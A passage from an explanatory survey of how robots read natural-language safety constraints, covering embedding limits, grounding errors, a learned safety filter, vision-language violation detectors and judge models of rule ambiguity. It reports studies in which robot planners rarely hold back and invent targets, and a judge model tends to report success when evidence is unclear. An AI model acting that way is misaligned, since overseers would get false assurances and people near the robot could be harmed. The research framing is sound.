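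Lo then derives limits that hold under extra assumptions. One applies when rewordings are close together, as users usually want. If both colour versions have a similarity of at least 1 − δ with a neutral caption such as "a pan and a mat, red and blue", each is at most √(2δ) away from that caption. The two versions are then at most 2√(2δ) apart, and no picture can separate their scores by more than that. If δ is 0.02, the maximum is 0.4. The 18 encoders used only about 25% to 35% of the available separation, so this limit does not explain their present failures.

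The training is a more likely cause. As with negation, the captions that CLIP compares in training usually mention different things, so it rarely needs binding to pick the right one. If both captions use the same words in a share r of comparisons, ignoring binding raises the training loss by at most r × log 2, plus a remainder that is tiny when unrelated captions are easy to tell apart. If r is one in 10,000, the first part is about 0.00007, whereas guessing on a single such comparison gives a loss of 0.69. Even binding every colour to the wrong object would raise a model's training loss only slightly.

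Nested phrases such as "the pan on the mat beside the hob" raise another difficulty, because swapped words can be harder to detect at deeper levels. Lo studies encoders that mark the roles of b parts, add the parts and rescale the sum, repeating this at every level of nesting. Swapping two words at depth D lowers the similarity by 2/bᴰ. With two parts per phrase, the drop is 1 at depth one, 0.5 at depth two and 0.25 at depth three. For encodings of 512 numbers, Lo's detection threshold is about 0.44, so only swaps at depths one and two are detectable.

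Lo proves the formula for an ideal case in which unrelated arrows are exactly at right angles. The version for embeddings of finite length relies on one estimate that Lo does not fully prove, although simulation results are consistent with it. The result also covers only encoders that combine phrases in this way, which a transformer need not do.

Each limit depends on something that a designer can change:

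| Limit | Assumption | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped words give the same embedding | Only the choice of words matters | Use word order |
| Swapped colours give the same picture embedding | One arrow per picture, formed as a sum | Keep several arrows, or learn another arrangement |
| Swapped captions stay close | Both must be near a neutral caption | Allow rewordings to spread out |
| Training barely rewards binding | Swapped captions are rare | Add swapped captions |
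| Deep swaps fade | Each level adds and rescales its parts | Keep the sentence structure until scoring |

Training CLIP with swapped captions helps somewhat. The resulting model, NegCLIP, raised accuracy on swapped captions in the SugarCrepe benchmark from 61% to 76%, where guessing scores 50%. Lo cautions that NegCLIP also differs from the models it was compared with in its data and in how much of the network was retrained. Its results were also uneven in Kang and colleagues' comparison. It beat plain CLIP by 72% to 61% on one binding benchmark but scored 22% on another, where guessing scores 25%.

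### Numbers, comparisons and the order of events

"Stay 2 m from the toddler" and "Stay 0.2 m from the toddler" have the same roles and word order, but a robot that mistakes the first for the second could come ten times too close. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested whether embeddings preserve such differences. It used 1,000 questions, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number, here 20% and 5%. An encoder was right if it embedded the question closer to the answer that met the condition.

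The 13 encoders averaged 54% accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. Encoders built from large language models averaged 56%, and older types 51%. Accuracy also varied with number format, averaging 62% for numbers such as 0.5 and 0.8 but only 50% for four-digit numbers. Writing 2 m rather than 2000 mm may therefore affect accuracy. However, each test used only one format, so none compared 0.2 with 2 directly.

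The encoders did markedly better on "over" than on "under", possibly because they are biased toward larger numbers. An encoder that always chose the larger number would get every "over" question right and every "under" question wrong, for an average of 50%. "Carry at least three plates" and "Carry at most three plates" differ in the same way, and many safety limits are maximums.

Encoders also tend to distinguish numbers less well when other words surround them. When Deng and colleagues changed a shareholding by one in an otherwise identical sentence, the similarity between the two sentences stayed close to 1. Comparing the numbers alone gave lower similarities, and most encoders did better when the questions contained little besides the number.

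Deng and colleagues also used a regression to recover the number from each embedding. They report that this worked better for the older encoders, even though those were worse at comparisons. The result is doubtful because the measure of fit, adjusted R², is above 1 for every encoder. That can happen only when the regression has at least as many inputs as the test has sentences. In that case, a higher value means a worse fit, so the finding could be the reverse of what they report.

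There is less evidence on the order of events, because Deng and colleagues left out questions about time as too complex. The averaging problem clearly still applies. "Turn off the hob before you move the pan" and "Move the pan before you turn off the hob" contain the same words but require opposite orders. "Move the pan after you turn off the hob" requires the same order as the first sentence, with a different word. A useful test would check whether an encoder places the first sentence closer to the third than to the second. TTCT's success with sequential constraints does not settle this, because TTCT learned from trajectories in which the events happened in a particular order.

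### Whether richer scoring removes the limits

One reply is that these problems come from representing a whole sentence as a single vector. ColBERT, a search model, instead keeps a vector for each word or piece of a word. For every word in the query, it finds the most similar word in the document, then adds up the similarity scores of these matches.

Fujimaki and Kato (2026) explain in *NumColBERT* why this still fails with numbers. The arrows for "2,000" and "20,000" may be almost the same, and a number is only one or two words among many. In a ten-word query, a sentence with the wrong number might score 1 on nine words and 0.9 on the number, for a total of 9.9. A sentence with a suitable number but looser wording might score only 9.5.

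One search method lengthens the vectors that represent important numbers in the query, so that a mismatch affects the ranking more, and trains the model to distinguish numerical conditions. On a search test with financial sentences, where 1 is a perfect ranking, the ColBERT search model scored 0.30 without changes, 0.50 after ordinary fine-tuning on numerical examples and 0.59 with the full method. Some of the gain may come from recognising units, because one part of the training worked just as well when it grouped sentences by unit alone, without checking whether the number met the condition. A ranking is also not enough for a safety judgement, because the top result may still violate the condition.

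For a robot with a distance sensor, extracting the limit from the sentence and comparing it with the measurement in code would be simpler. The code would compare 0.2 with 2 exactly, leaving only the risk of extracting the wrong number, unit or direction of comparison.

For pictures, Kang and colleagues compare every piece of the caption with every patch of the image, then train a small network on the resulting 30-by-197 grid of similarities. Each spatial word, such as "above", gets its own fixed row of random numbers so that the network can recognise it. Accuracy rose from 31% to 64% on a test of spatial relations and from 20% to 40% on a difficult colour-binding test. Guessing scores 25% on both tests.

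Keeping more arrows alone was not enough. In a version trained on synthetic pictures, accuracy on the spatial test fell from 63% to 49% without the fixed rows, and to 29% when a different small network read the grid. The method also gives "below" and "in front of" the same row, because it works with positions in a flat image. A robot using it could not distinguish a ban on putting the pan below the shelf from a ban on putting it in front.

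*Native Hierarchical and Compositional Representations with Subspace Embeddings* (Moreira, Marinho and colleagues, 2026) represents each sentence by a set of directions and measures how much of one set lies inside another. If "dog" is a line and "animal" is a plane containing it, all of "dog" lies inside "animal", but only half of "animal" lies inside "dog". Cosine similarity cannot express this difference because it is the same both ways. Inclusion suits safety conditions, since a ban on hot pans on mats covers a hot pan on a plastic mat, but a ban on hot pans on plastic mats does not cover every hot pan on a mat. The main experiments test hierarchies, entailment and negation, so it remains unclear how well the method would separate "pan on mat" from "mat on pan".

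A model can also read the sentence and the scene together. It can then use the word "on" to decide what to check in the picture, so the limits on comparing two finished embeddings no longer apply. This is slower than using a dual encoder, which can embed millions of pictures in advance. The extra speed matters for a search engine, but much less for a kitchen robot checking a dozen constraints against one scene.

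Joint reading does not remove the training problem. Lo's result about the small reward for binding does not depend on the model's design, so it also applies to a joint reader trained in the same way to match captions. It does not apply to language models that learn by predicting the next word, but these can still do badly on numerical conditions. In results that Fujimaki and Kato cite, GPT-4o-mini rated how relevant each financial sentence was to a query and scored 0.36, below the 0.50 of fine-tuned ColBERT. GPT-4o-mini is a small and now old model with no special training for the task, so current models may do much better.

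## Linking the words to the scene

Suppose a robot correctly reads the instruction "Never put a pan hotter than 60 °C on the plastic mat by the sink", including the "never", the temperature and the roles of pan and mat. It can still melt the mat if its vision software mistakes the cork mat for the plastic one. In a *grounding error* like this, the system reads the sentence correctly but links part of it to the wrong object, place or event, or to nothing.

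A robot can choose the wrong object for reasons other than a grounding error. If two plastic mats lie by the sink, the sentence does not specify which one the cook means, so the robot can pick the wrong one even if its vision is working. If a model treats cork as a kind of plastic, it has misunderstood the word and will make the same mistake in every kitchen. One way to locate the fault is to identify the right object by hand, for example by marking the plastic mat on the robot's map, and run the same check again. If the judgement is now correct, the error was in the grounding. If it is still wrong, the system misinterpreted the sentence or made an error in a later step.

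Grounding covers more than nouns. "On", for example, requires the robot to detect contact.

### Going to a remembered place

Some robot policies hardly use the scene to interpret an instruction. *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a benchmark that alters familiar test scenes, describes a policy told to put salad dressing in a basket. When the researchers removed the dressing, the arm still made the grasping motion where the dressing usually stood. It also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters, so the policy was not interpreting the instruction and had no meaning to link to the scene.

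*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) distinguishes this failure from one in which the words do have an effect. The researchers kept a scene unchanged and asked for a different object in it. Three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, still moved the arm to the location for the scene's original task. Other models responded to the new instruction, but they moved the arm to where the requested object had been during training, even if something else was there now.

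The second failure is a grounding error. Ordinary tests can miss it because the remembered location is correct as long as nobody moves the object. If someone moved the milk, a safety filter with the same error would protect the milk's usual location and fail to stop the arm from hitting the milk.

### How the language-conditioned filter works

The filter that Tabbara and colleagues published in August 2026 uses one learned function, which takes the camera images and the sentence and outputs a safety score. It has no separate step for finding the named object.

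As described earlier, the failure function *h* is the distance to the named object minus the distance allowed, and V is the best margin that any policy could still maintain. The distance counts every part of the arm and anything the arm holds. During training, the filter learns V one step at a time from the rule

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over actions of V(next state) }

The value *V* of a state is the smaller of the current margin *h* and the best value the robot can reach in one step. Suppose the minimum allowed distance is 2 cm and the arm is 8 cm from the box, so *h* is 6. If the arm is moving so fast that it will come within 1 cm of the box whatever it does, the best value it can reach is −1, so *V* is −1 even though the arm is still 8 cm away.

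In practice, a neural network scores each action in each state by estimating the worst margin the robot would reach if it took that action and then acted as safely as possible. A second network, the safety policy, learns to choose actions with high scores.

The encoder of π0.5, the vision-language-action model from the exclusion experiments, converts the images and the sentence into 968 lists of numbers. The filter averages these into the single list of 2,048 numbers mentioned earlier, which both networks receive instead of the images and the sentence. Averaging saves memory but may lose some information about where objects are, much as averaging the lists for a sentence's words loses their order. Tabbara and colleagues also tried a learned weighting rather than a plain average. With it, the robot in the grasping task touched unnamed objects more freely, in 84% of runs, up from 74%, without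 hitting the named one more often. In a wiping task, both kinds of contact became more common. The weighting would also raise the memory needed for stored training data from about 0.8 to 740 gigabytes.

When the robot is running, the filter works as follows:

1. An ordinary controller, which knows the task but not the constraint, proposes an action.
2. If the action's score reaches a small positive threshold, the robot carries it out.
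3. Otherwise the filter generates 100 slightly altered versions of the action. In the block-stacking tasks it adds 100 suggestions from the safety policy.
4. It discards every candidate that scores too low and carries out the remaining one closest to the original proposal.
5. If no candidate remains, it uses the safety policy's average action.

The filter takes about 220 milliseconds to choose a replacement action, but the robot needs a new action every 50 milliseconds. The simulator pauses until the filter finishes, but events in a real kitchen would continue.

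### How much the filter prevents

Tabbara and colleagues tested the filter on 50 scenes per task. They also trained a version that received the exact position of every object and a code for the active constraint, so it did not have to link words to the scene.

| Task and measure | No filter | Exact positions | Cameras and sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 46% |
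| Grasping: finished the task | 100% | 60% | 40% |
| Wiping: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 48% | 72% |
| Wiping: dirt removed | 62% | 9% | 6% |
| Stacking three blocks: grasped the right ones in order | 0% | 82% | 80% |
| Stacking four blocks: grasped the right ones in order | 0% | 94% | 64% |

In the wiping task, the camera version prevented one in seven collisions but also kept the robot from doing nearly all of the wiping. The grasping result was better, but the robot still hit a forbidden object in almost half the scenes.

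The middle column helps show where the errors came from. In grasping, the two versions had the same collision rate, so better grounding alone might not have made the filter much safer. The camera version did 24 points worse in wiping and 30 points worse in the four-block task, which suggests that linking the words to the images was a large part of the problem in those tasks. The comparison is only rough, because equal rates can have different causes. From videos of the failures in grasping and wiping, the researchers concluded that the main difficulty was telling from a flat image whether the arm was touching an object or only passing in front of it. If so, the filter may have found the right bottle but misjudged the contact.

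A filter could lower the collision rate by avoiding every object, so Tabbara and colleagues also steered the arm towards one object named in the constraint and one that was not. In grasping, the robot touched the named object in 26% of runs and the unnamed one in 74%. In wiping, the figures were 38% and 56%. The constraint had a clear effect in grasping and a weaker one in wiping.

They then repeated the test with objects the filter had not been trained on: a moka pot, a yellow book and a white box. In grasping, contact with the named object doubled to 52%, while contact with the unnamed object fell to 60%. The gap between the two shrank from 48 points to eight. If each figure comes from 50 runs, as in the main test, eight points is a difference of four runs, which could be chance. The grasping results therefore give little sign that the filter could still distinguish which object to protect,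 although Tabbara and colleagues describe the results overall as partial transfer to new constraints. In wiping, the gap fell only from 18 points to 14, but the named object was hit in more than half the runs.

In the three-block stacking task, a filter could get the order right without using the sentence, by always steering towards the farther block. One block is the base, so the robot first chooses between the other two, and the researchers always placed the named block farther from the gripper. With four blocks, the robot first chooses among three, and this shortcut no longer identifies the target, which may be one reason the camera version did worse. Placing the named block nearest in half of the scenes would show whether the filter had learned the shortcut.

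### When the named object is not there

In one variation, Tabbara and colleagues replaced the two movable blocks with cylinders but left the word "cube" in the constraint. For example, the constraint might mention a purple cube when the only purple object was a cylinder and the only cube was the base of the stack, in another colour. The filter guided the robot to the cylinder of the named colour, in the right order, in 64% of runs, compared with 72% when the constraint correctly said "cylinder". The researchers infer that the filter can rely on colour when no movable object has the named shape. However, this was the three-block task, so steering towards the farther object could explain some of the successes.

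Choosing the cylinder is not obviously correct. The argument for it is that people often use slightly wrong words, and the rest of the description can still identify one object. A person asked for "the purple cube" would probably pass the purple cylinder, and a robot that stopped at every such slip would be tiresome to work with.

The argument for refusing is that the mismatch is evidence that something is wrong. The cube may be out of view, the robot may be at the wrong table, or its vision may have failed. Choosing the nearest match ignores that evidence and always selects something, however poor the match. Tabbara and colleagues think the answer depends on what the user intended, which the filter cannot know.

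The answer also seems to depend on whether the sentence requests something or forbids it. If the robot declines a request, the cook has to repeat it, but nothing gets damaged. Declining a prohibition could mean either dropping the constraint or stopping work until someone explains it. Suppose the robot cannot find the plastic mat because a towel covers it. If the robot drops the constraint because it assumes an absent mat cannot melt, it may put the hot pan on the towel. If it stops work, the mat is safe but dinner is late. Protecting the nearest match, such as a plastic tray, does little harm but leaves the mat unprotected. For prohibitions, it therefore seems sensible to protect close matches and keep looking for the real object.

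Current models tend to pick an object even when the instruction does not identify one in the scene. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel et al., 2026) tested six vision-language models as robot planners on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some named an object that was not in the picture, such as a rubber duck. Others, such as "move the wooden block", fitted several objects equally well. The models held back or asked a question in 41.3% of cases when the object was missing, but in only 2.6% when several objects fitted. Across all the instructions, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, held back on 39.0%, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a model made for robots, held back on 16.5%.

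Yeke and colleagues had a language model sort the cases in which GPT-5.4 should have held back but did not. In the largest group, with 964 cases, GPT-5.4 chose arbitrarily among several possible targets. In 702 cases it treated an uncertain object as clearly seen, and in 430 it invented a target that the picture did not support. GPT-5.4 held back less often when given more time to reason, perhaps because it used the time to construct a workable plan.

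Telling the models that they were allowed to decline, and adding a few examples, raised the rate for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 from 18.2% to 93.6% on a sample of 1,000 instructions. However, every instruction in the benchmark calls for holding back, so a model that declined everything would score 100%. *VLN-NF* (2026), which studies robots that search a building for an object, reports that an agent given the option of answering "not found" could give up too early. The agent has to explore before it can conclude that an object is absent, because one view of a room does not show what is behind the door. Yeke and colleagues count 287 of GPT-5.4's plans as failures because they included a search and assumed that it would succeed. In a real kitchen, looking in the cupboard first would often be right, as long as the plan also covered finding nothing.

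A robot that does nothing has not necessarily refused. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (2026) pairs each instruction that conflicts with the scene and a matching instruction that does not. It counts inaction as evidence of refusal only if the robot can do the task in the matching case and suppresses the whole behaviour in the conflicting one. The stalls in the OpenVLA prohibition study would not count, because the robot stalled about as often on ordinary requests.

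### Vision-language models as violation detectors

A general model that could recognise a violation in a picture would remove the need for a hand-written failure function. Tabbara and colleagues had this aim when they tested the eleven vision-language models mentioned earlier. Each model received two camera views of the same moment and a constraint such as "avoid the wine bottle".

| Model | Violations caught | Safe scenes recognised |
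|---|---|---|
| RoboBrain2.0-32B | 85.6% | 35.6% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 56.4% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 55.2% | 77.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 33.2% | 94.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.0% | 74.8% |
| Cosmos v3 Nano | 9.2% | 98.0% |
| RoboBrain2.5-8B | 1.6% | 100% |
| Cosmos v2-8b | 1.2% | 100% |
| Cosmos v3 Super | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | 100% |

RoboBrain2.0-32B caught the most violations, but it also flagged 64.4% of the safe scenes. Its high detection rate came mostly from flagging more scenes overall, rather than from better distinguishing violations from safe scenes. Qwen2.5-VL-7B flagged 30% of the violations and 25% of the safe scenes, which is close to what flagging scenes at random would produce.

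The researchers also asked the models which object the gripper was holding and which was closest to it, without giving any constraint. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 answered correctly 74% and 73% of the time, and no other model did better than 52% on either question. Because these questions contain no constraint to misread, much of the models' difficulty must lie in perceiving the scene. Sequences of ten images did not help, and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 caught only 37.6% of those that contained a violation.

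Some violations may also have been impossible to see. The correct answers came from the simulator's record of contacts, and two small images do not always show whether a gripper is touching a bottle or a few millimetres away.

A newer benchmark, *FailBench*, gave a similar result. Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan (2026) collected 2,197 recorded attempts at robot tasks from 14 sources and asked 13 models whether each attempt had succeeded. Judging success differs from judging a violation, but both require a model to link a sentence to what happened in a scene. Models were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a model recognises, where guessing scores 0.50. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77, close to the 0.76 that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 reached on violations.

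The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but badly when it depended on contact. On assembly tasks, where a peg might stop just short of its hole, none scored above 0.60. Five models trained specifically to detect robot failures all scored below every general model except the smallest. When the evidence was unclear, the model whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues examined tended to report success, which in a safety check would be equivalent to missing a violation.

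Enlarging the relevant part of the picture raised average accuracy slightly, from 0.773 to 0.797. One copy of Gemini 3 Flash chose the region that would decide the outcome, and another judged the enlarged region. This corrected 223 verdicts but made 160 correct ones wrong. The gain suggests that part of the problem is the small size of the decisive detail in a picture of the whole workspace.

Other sensors might help more, especially with contact and heat. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (November 2026) tested versions of Qwen, InternVL and LLaVA-OneVision in three robot settings. Adding the robot's own motion data and laser distance measurements could improve the predictions, while the value of earlier images depended on the model. The study also separates useful warnings from those that come too early or too late, which accuracy on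 single images does not measure. Stronger models are now available, and newer ones may well see better. But a robot cannot determine from ordinary photographs whether a pan is at 55 or 65 °C, so it would still need a sensor such as a cheap thermometer.

### Designs that keep the steps apart

A modular design first turns the sentence into a rule, then finds the objects, and then enforces a distance or speed. Because the steps are separate, an engineer can inspect the result of each one.

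The system in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the user's sentence to OWLv2, a model that finds objects from a description. OWLv2 draws a box around each match in the camera image. The system then projects the boxes onto the floor plan, adds them to the failure set and updates the safety filter. In one simulated home, the robot had to avoid a floor mat and some weights. When the instruction named "floormat and weights", the forbidden area was 0.83 times the correct size. When it named the "exercise station", the area was 4.04 times too large and covered most of the room.

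The second result is only partly a grounding error, since "exercise station" might reasonably include the floor around the mat. The size ratio can also mislead. If the system marks the wrong mat, but that mat is the same size as the correct one, the ratio is a perfect 1 even though the two areas do not overlap. Santos and colleagues therefore also measured overlap, which was fairly low for every wording, partly because the system ignored distant parts of an object.

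Such mistakes are visible on the map, which would show that the robot has blocked off half the room. The update rule only adds to the failure set. If the detector misses the mat in one image, it can add the mat when the robot comes closer, but a false detection stays on the map. This is reasonable for a safety device, though over a long day false detections might accumulate until the robot has no free floor left.

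Feng and colleagues, whose robot fills in a form for each instruction, replace the boxes with outlines. One vision model finds the region that matches the description, and another finds accurate object boundaries. The system keeps only the objects that overlap enough with the matching region. They compared this with the method of Santos and colleagues, giving both methods the same safety filter so that the difference would come mainly from grounding. On instructions such as "avoid rugs", the robot respected the constraint in every run with outlines and in 70% of runs with boxes. Areas that were too large kept it from its goal in 5% of runs with outlines and 45% with boxes.

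On instructions such as "avoid going beneath the table", the box method did nearly as well, with 96% against 100%. But it has no representation of "beneath". It projects every box onto the floor, which happens to cover the space under a table. The robot would also block the floor under a hanging lamp if someone only asked it not to bump into the lamp. The map alone would not reveal this error when the instruction is about going underneath, because the forbidden area then looks right.

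A missed object is also easy to overlook on a map. If no outline matches "standing desk" closely enough, the system marks nothing, and the map looks the same as it would for a room without a desk. The filter then permits the robot to drive under the desk. A system could at least report when it finds no match for a named object, so that someone can check whether the object is there.

In *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation*, Brunke, Zhang and colleagues use a language model to supply common-sense constraints, such as not carrying a cup of water above a laptop. The system first divides the scene into objects and embeds an image of each one. It then gives each object the label from a fixed list whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding, so an object missing from the list still gets a label. The language model then classifies each combination of a labelled object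 and one of 12 spatial relations as dangerous or not. The system turns each resulting constraint into a region that the gripper must not enter. On a test set of more than 50 constraints, the language model found 99% of the correct ones, but only 60% of the constraints it produced were correct.

In 40 trajectories under human remote control, the filter allowed no violations. Without it, a robot carrying water near a laptop and books broke a constraint 59% of the time. The result is impressive as a test of enforcement, but Brunke and colleagues counted only violations of the constraints that their own system had generated. If the system had labelled the laptop as a book, it might have produced no rule about water above it, and then carrying the cup over the keyboard would not have counted as a violation. Someone has to compare the list of labels with the objects on the table to detect that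 error, and the modular design makes this possible.

Tabbara and colleagues' filter has no list or map to inspect. The link between the phrase "milk box" and the object is somewhere in an average of 968 lists of numbers, so an engineer can only infer it from behaviour, for instance by steering the arm towards named and unnamed objects. However, a learned filter might one day handle constraints such as "do not spill the soup", which no fixed distance from an object can express, although the filter's experiments so far have also used distances.

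## Judge models: telling an unclear rule from an unreliable reader

A person who knows the rule "Do not spill the soup" and watches the robot can usually tell whether it spilled any. A judge model does a similar task from a prompt containing the written rule, a record of what the agent did and a request for a verdict in a set format. A program then extracts the verdict from the reply. Researchers have mostly tested judge models on text, such as a chatbot's answers or a log of a software agent's actions.

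A judge model that reads the rule and the record together avoids the limits of comparing two separately computed embeddings, but it can still misread the rule or give it too little weight.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) took 1,000 health conversations with written criteria for the chatbot's reply, used a language model to reverse each criterion, and compared the judge's verdicts on the two versions. A judge that follows the criteria should usually flip its verdict, but the verdict flipped in only 16.8% of pairs with the model Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct, because a reply that never mentions doctors fails both "advises seeing a doctor" and "advises against seeing a doctor". But the researchers also looked over the reversed criteria by hand, so this probably explains only part of the result.

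### Two kinds of evidence

When judge models disagree, their verdicts alone don't show whether the rule is unclear or some of the judges are unreliable. Suppose a robot puts a pan at 180 °C on a cool plastic mat by the sink, and three of five judges report a violation. If the rule was the cook's original, "Never put the pan on the mat while it is hot", the cook needs to rephrase it. If the rule was "Never put a pan hotter than 60 °C on the plastic mat by the sink", and the log records the temperature and the mat, then the rule is fine and the two judges that reported no violation are unreliable.

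Evidence of an unclear rule is that competent readers disagree about the same case after reading the same words. Evidence of an unreliable reader is that its verdict changes when someone rewords a clear rule without changing its meaning. Using both tests together narrows down the cause:

| | Readers agree | Readers disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts survive rewording** | The rule is probably clear, unless everyone misreads it in the same way. | The rule is probably unclear, or the readers differ about what counts as harm. |
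| **Verdicts change with rewording** | The readers are unreliable and happen to agree on one wording. | Either could be at fault, so the next step is to find steadier readers. |

The first test works only if the readers are competent, and the second works only if the rewording preserves the meaning. Both conditions are hard to check.

### Disagreement as a measure of ambiguity

Courts have long dealt with rules that reasonable people read differently. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, apply some of the courts' methods to rules for AI. They start from a set of reasonable interpreters, whose way of reading must rely on the rule's text, have some legal or practical justification, and not contradict itself. If P(y) is the share of interpreters who reach verdict y, their disagreement about a case is the entropy

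D = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

With two possible verdicts, D is 0 when all the interpreters agree and 1 when they split evenly. Among five judges, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97.

He and colleagues turned the principles that Anthropic had published for its model Claude into 56 rules and asked five open models to judge whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each one. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two of them, one about recognising a right to equality and one about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85%. The figures are high partly because a single dissenting judge is enough for a conversation to count as a disagreement. Many ordinary conversations, such as a request for a cake recipe, also have little to do with such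 rules, which makes compliance hard to judge.

Lawyers reduce this kind of disagreement with *canons of interpretation*, rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Some readers also follow a broader theory, such as textualism, which stays close to the words, or purposivism, which gives more weight to the rule's aim. He et al. wrote 12 strategies based on these ideas and told all five judges to follow the same one. On the five rules that had divided the judges most, disagreement was at or near its highest when the judges had no strategy, but not every strategy helped with every rule.

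A shared strategy can produce agreement without making the rule any clearer. If the judges all took a pronoun to refer to the nearest noun, they would agree on the cook's sentence, but they would agree that "it" means the mat.

### Rewriting a rule until readers agree

He et al. also tried changing the rules. They gave one judge model each of the 12 strategies in turn, so that it acted as 12 interpreters. In each round, a smaller model proposed ten new wordings of a rule, and the program kept the one that caused the least disagreement on a set of difficult conversations. The rounds stopped once the improvement fell below 0.01. In a second version, the researchers trained the smaller model by reinforcement learning to write revisions, with a penalty for changing too many characters.

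On 5,000 new conversations, the best revisions nearly eliminated disagreement. In shortened form, they were:

| Original: the response must … | Revised: the response must … | D before | D after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture and cruelty | not promote or condone torture or cruelty | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy and property rights | not infringe upon anyone's privacy or property rights | 0.345 | 0.096 |
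| respect freedom of thought and expression | not contain content that violates these freedoms | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| minimise overall threats to humanity | prioritise actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimise long-term risks for humanity | prioritise actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first revision shows how this can go wrong. A cake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so on a literal reading it breaks the original rule, but it complies with the revised one. The new rule is clearer because it requires less. He and colleagues use this rule as an example of how meaning can drift, although their discussion swaps the two versions. Most of their seven human readers saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions they selected. The weaker rule may well be what the company wanted for a chatbot, but when a safety condition is revised, someone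 should check whether the revision removed disagreement by dropping part of the protection.

### Stress tests of a published specification

A *model specification* is a document in which a company sets out how its models should behave. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, looked for flaws in OpenAI's specification by finding requests that models answered differently. They used language models to write over 410,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. Twelve models answered the requests, and a language model scored each answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value. The researchers measured disagreement by the spread of these scores.

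Three of the twelve models, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, then judged whether answers from five OpenAI models, including o3 itself, complied with the specification. The judges found that all five models violated it on 0.7% of the requests where their answers were similar, and on 9.7% of those where their answers differed most. Zhang and colleagues conclude that disagreement between models strongly predicts problems in the specification. The evidence is indirect, because a model can understand a rule and still not follow it. Requests that set two values against each other may simply be harder to answer well.

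Disagreement among the three judges is more direct evidence, since they assessed the same answers under the same rules. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% as problematic, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, compared with about 52% if they had flagged answers at random at those rates. Their agreement therefore covered 20 of the 48 percentage points between chance and perfect agreement, which gives a *Fleiss' kappa* of 0.42.

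In one case, a chatbot gave a parent the homeschool science curriculum they asked for, which left out evolution and climate change. o3 judged the response acceptable because the curriculum contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that omitting two well-established theories broke the requirement of factual accuracy. The specification could settle this by stating whether an omission counts as a factual inaccuracy. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attribute most of them to different interpretations rather than mistakes. They also found that no judge was consistently strict or lenient. This fits their explanation, but unreliable readers would also behave this way. Agreement rates cannot distinguish the two explanations without repeated runs or rewordings.

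### Misread tasks, unclear rules and different values

Human readers disagree too. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three reasons. In an *operational failure*, the reader misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. In *policy ambiguity*, the wording leaves room for interpretation. In *value pluralism*, readers hold different views of what is harmful, and clearer wording alone would not make them agree.

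Asking people to explain every label is expensive, and their explanations may not match how they actually decided. Oesterling and colleagues instead train a small model to predict each reader's labels from features of the text, such as "the user asks for advice" or "the model changes the subject". The result is a short list of rules that someone can compare with another reader's. To test this, the researchers told GPT-4o to label texts as if weapons were safe, and then as if drugs were safe, and the difference appeared in the lists. The lists only approximate how a reader labels texts. For five language models, they predicted between 71% and 83% of the labels.

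The researchers applied this to 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and compared individual raters with safety experts. Raters were supposed to judge the chatbot's reply, but some flagged a conversation because the user had written something harmful, even though the reply was safe. They had misread the task, so rewriting the safety policy would not have helped. Others flagged replies that changed the subject instead of refusing outright, and the policy did not specify whether changing the subject was enough.

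Oesterling and colleagues also include deflection among the differences they attribute to values. When a user insisted that the Earth is flat and the chatbot pleasantly changed the subject, millennial raters were more likely than older raters to call the reply unsafe. So the same behaviour is an example of both an unclear policy and a difference in values. Oesterling and colleagues accept that the boundary between the two is unclear, because clarifying a policy often means choosing whose values it will follow. A cook who defines "too hot", for example, is also deciding how much risk to the mat is acceptable.

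### Separating doubt from disagreement

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, propose a score called DELTA, which also counts the doubts of individual readers. It uses a set of cases and a set of raters. Each rater answers two questions about a case: whether the rule permits it, and whether the rule prohibits it. A rater who answers "permits" and "does not prohibit" gets x = 1, and one who answers the opposite gets x = 0. A rater who answers yes to both or no to both gets x = 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the score for the case is

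d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

and the score for the rule is the average of d over the cases. It runs from 0 for complete agreement to 1 for maximum ambiguity.

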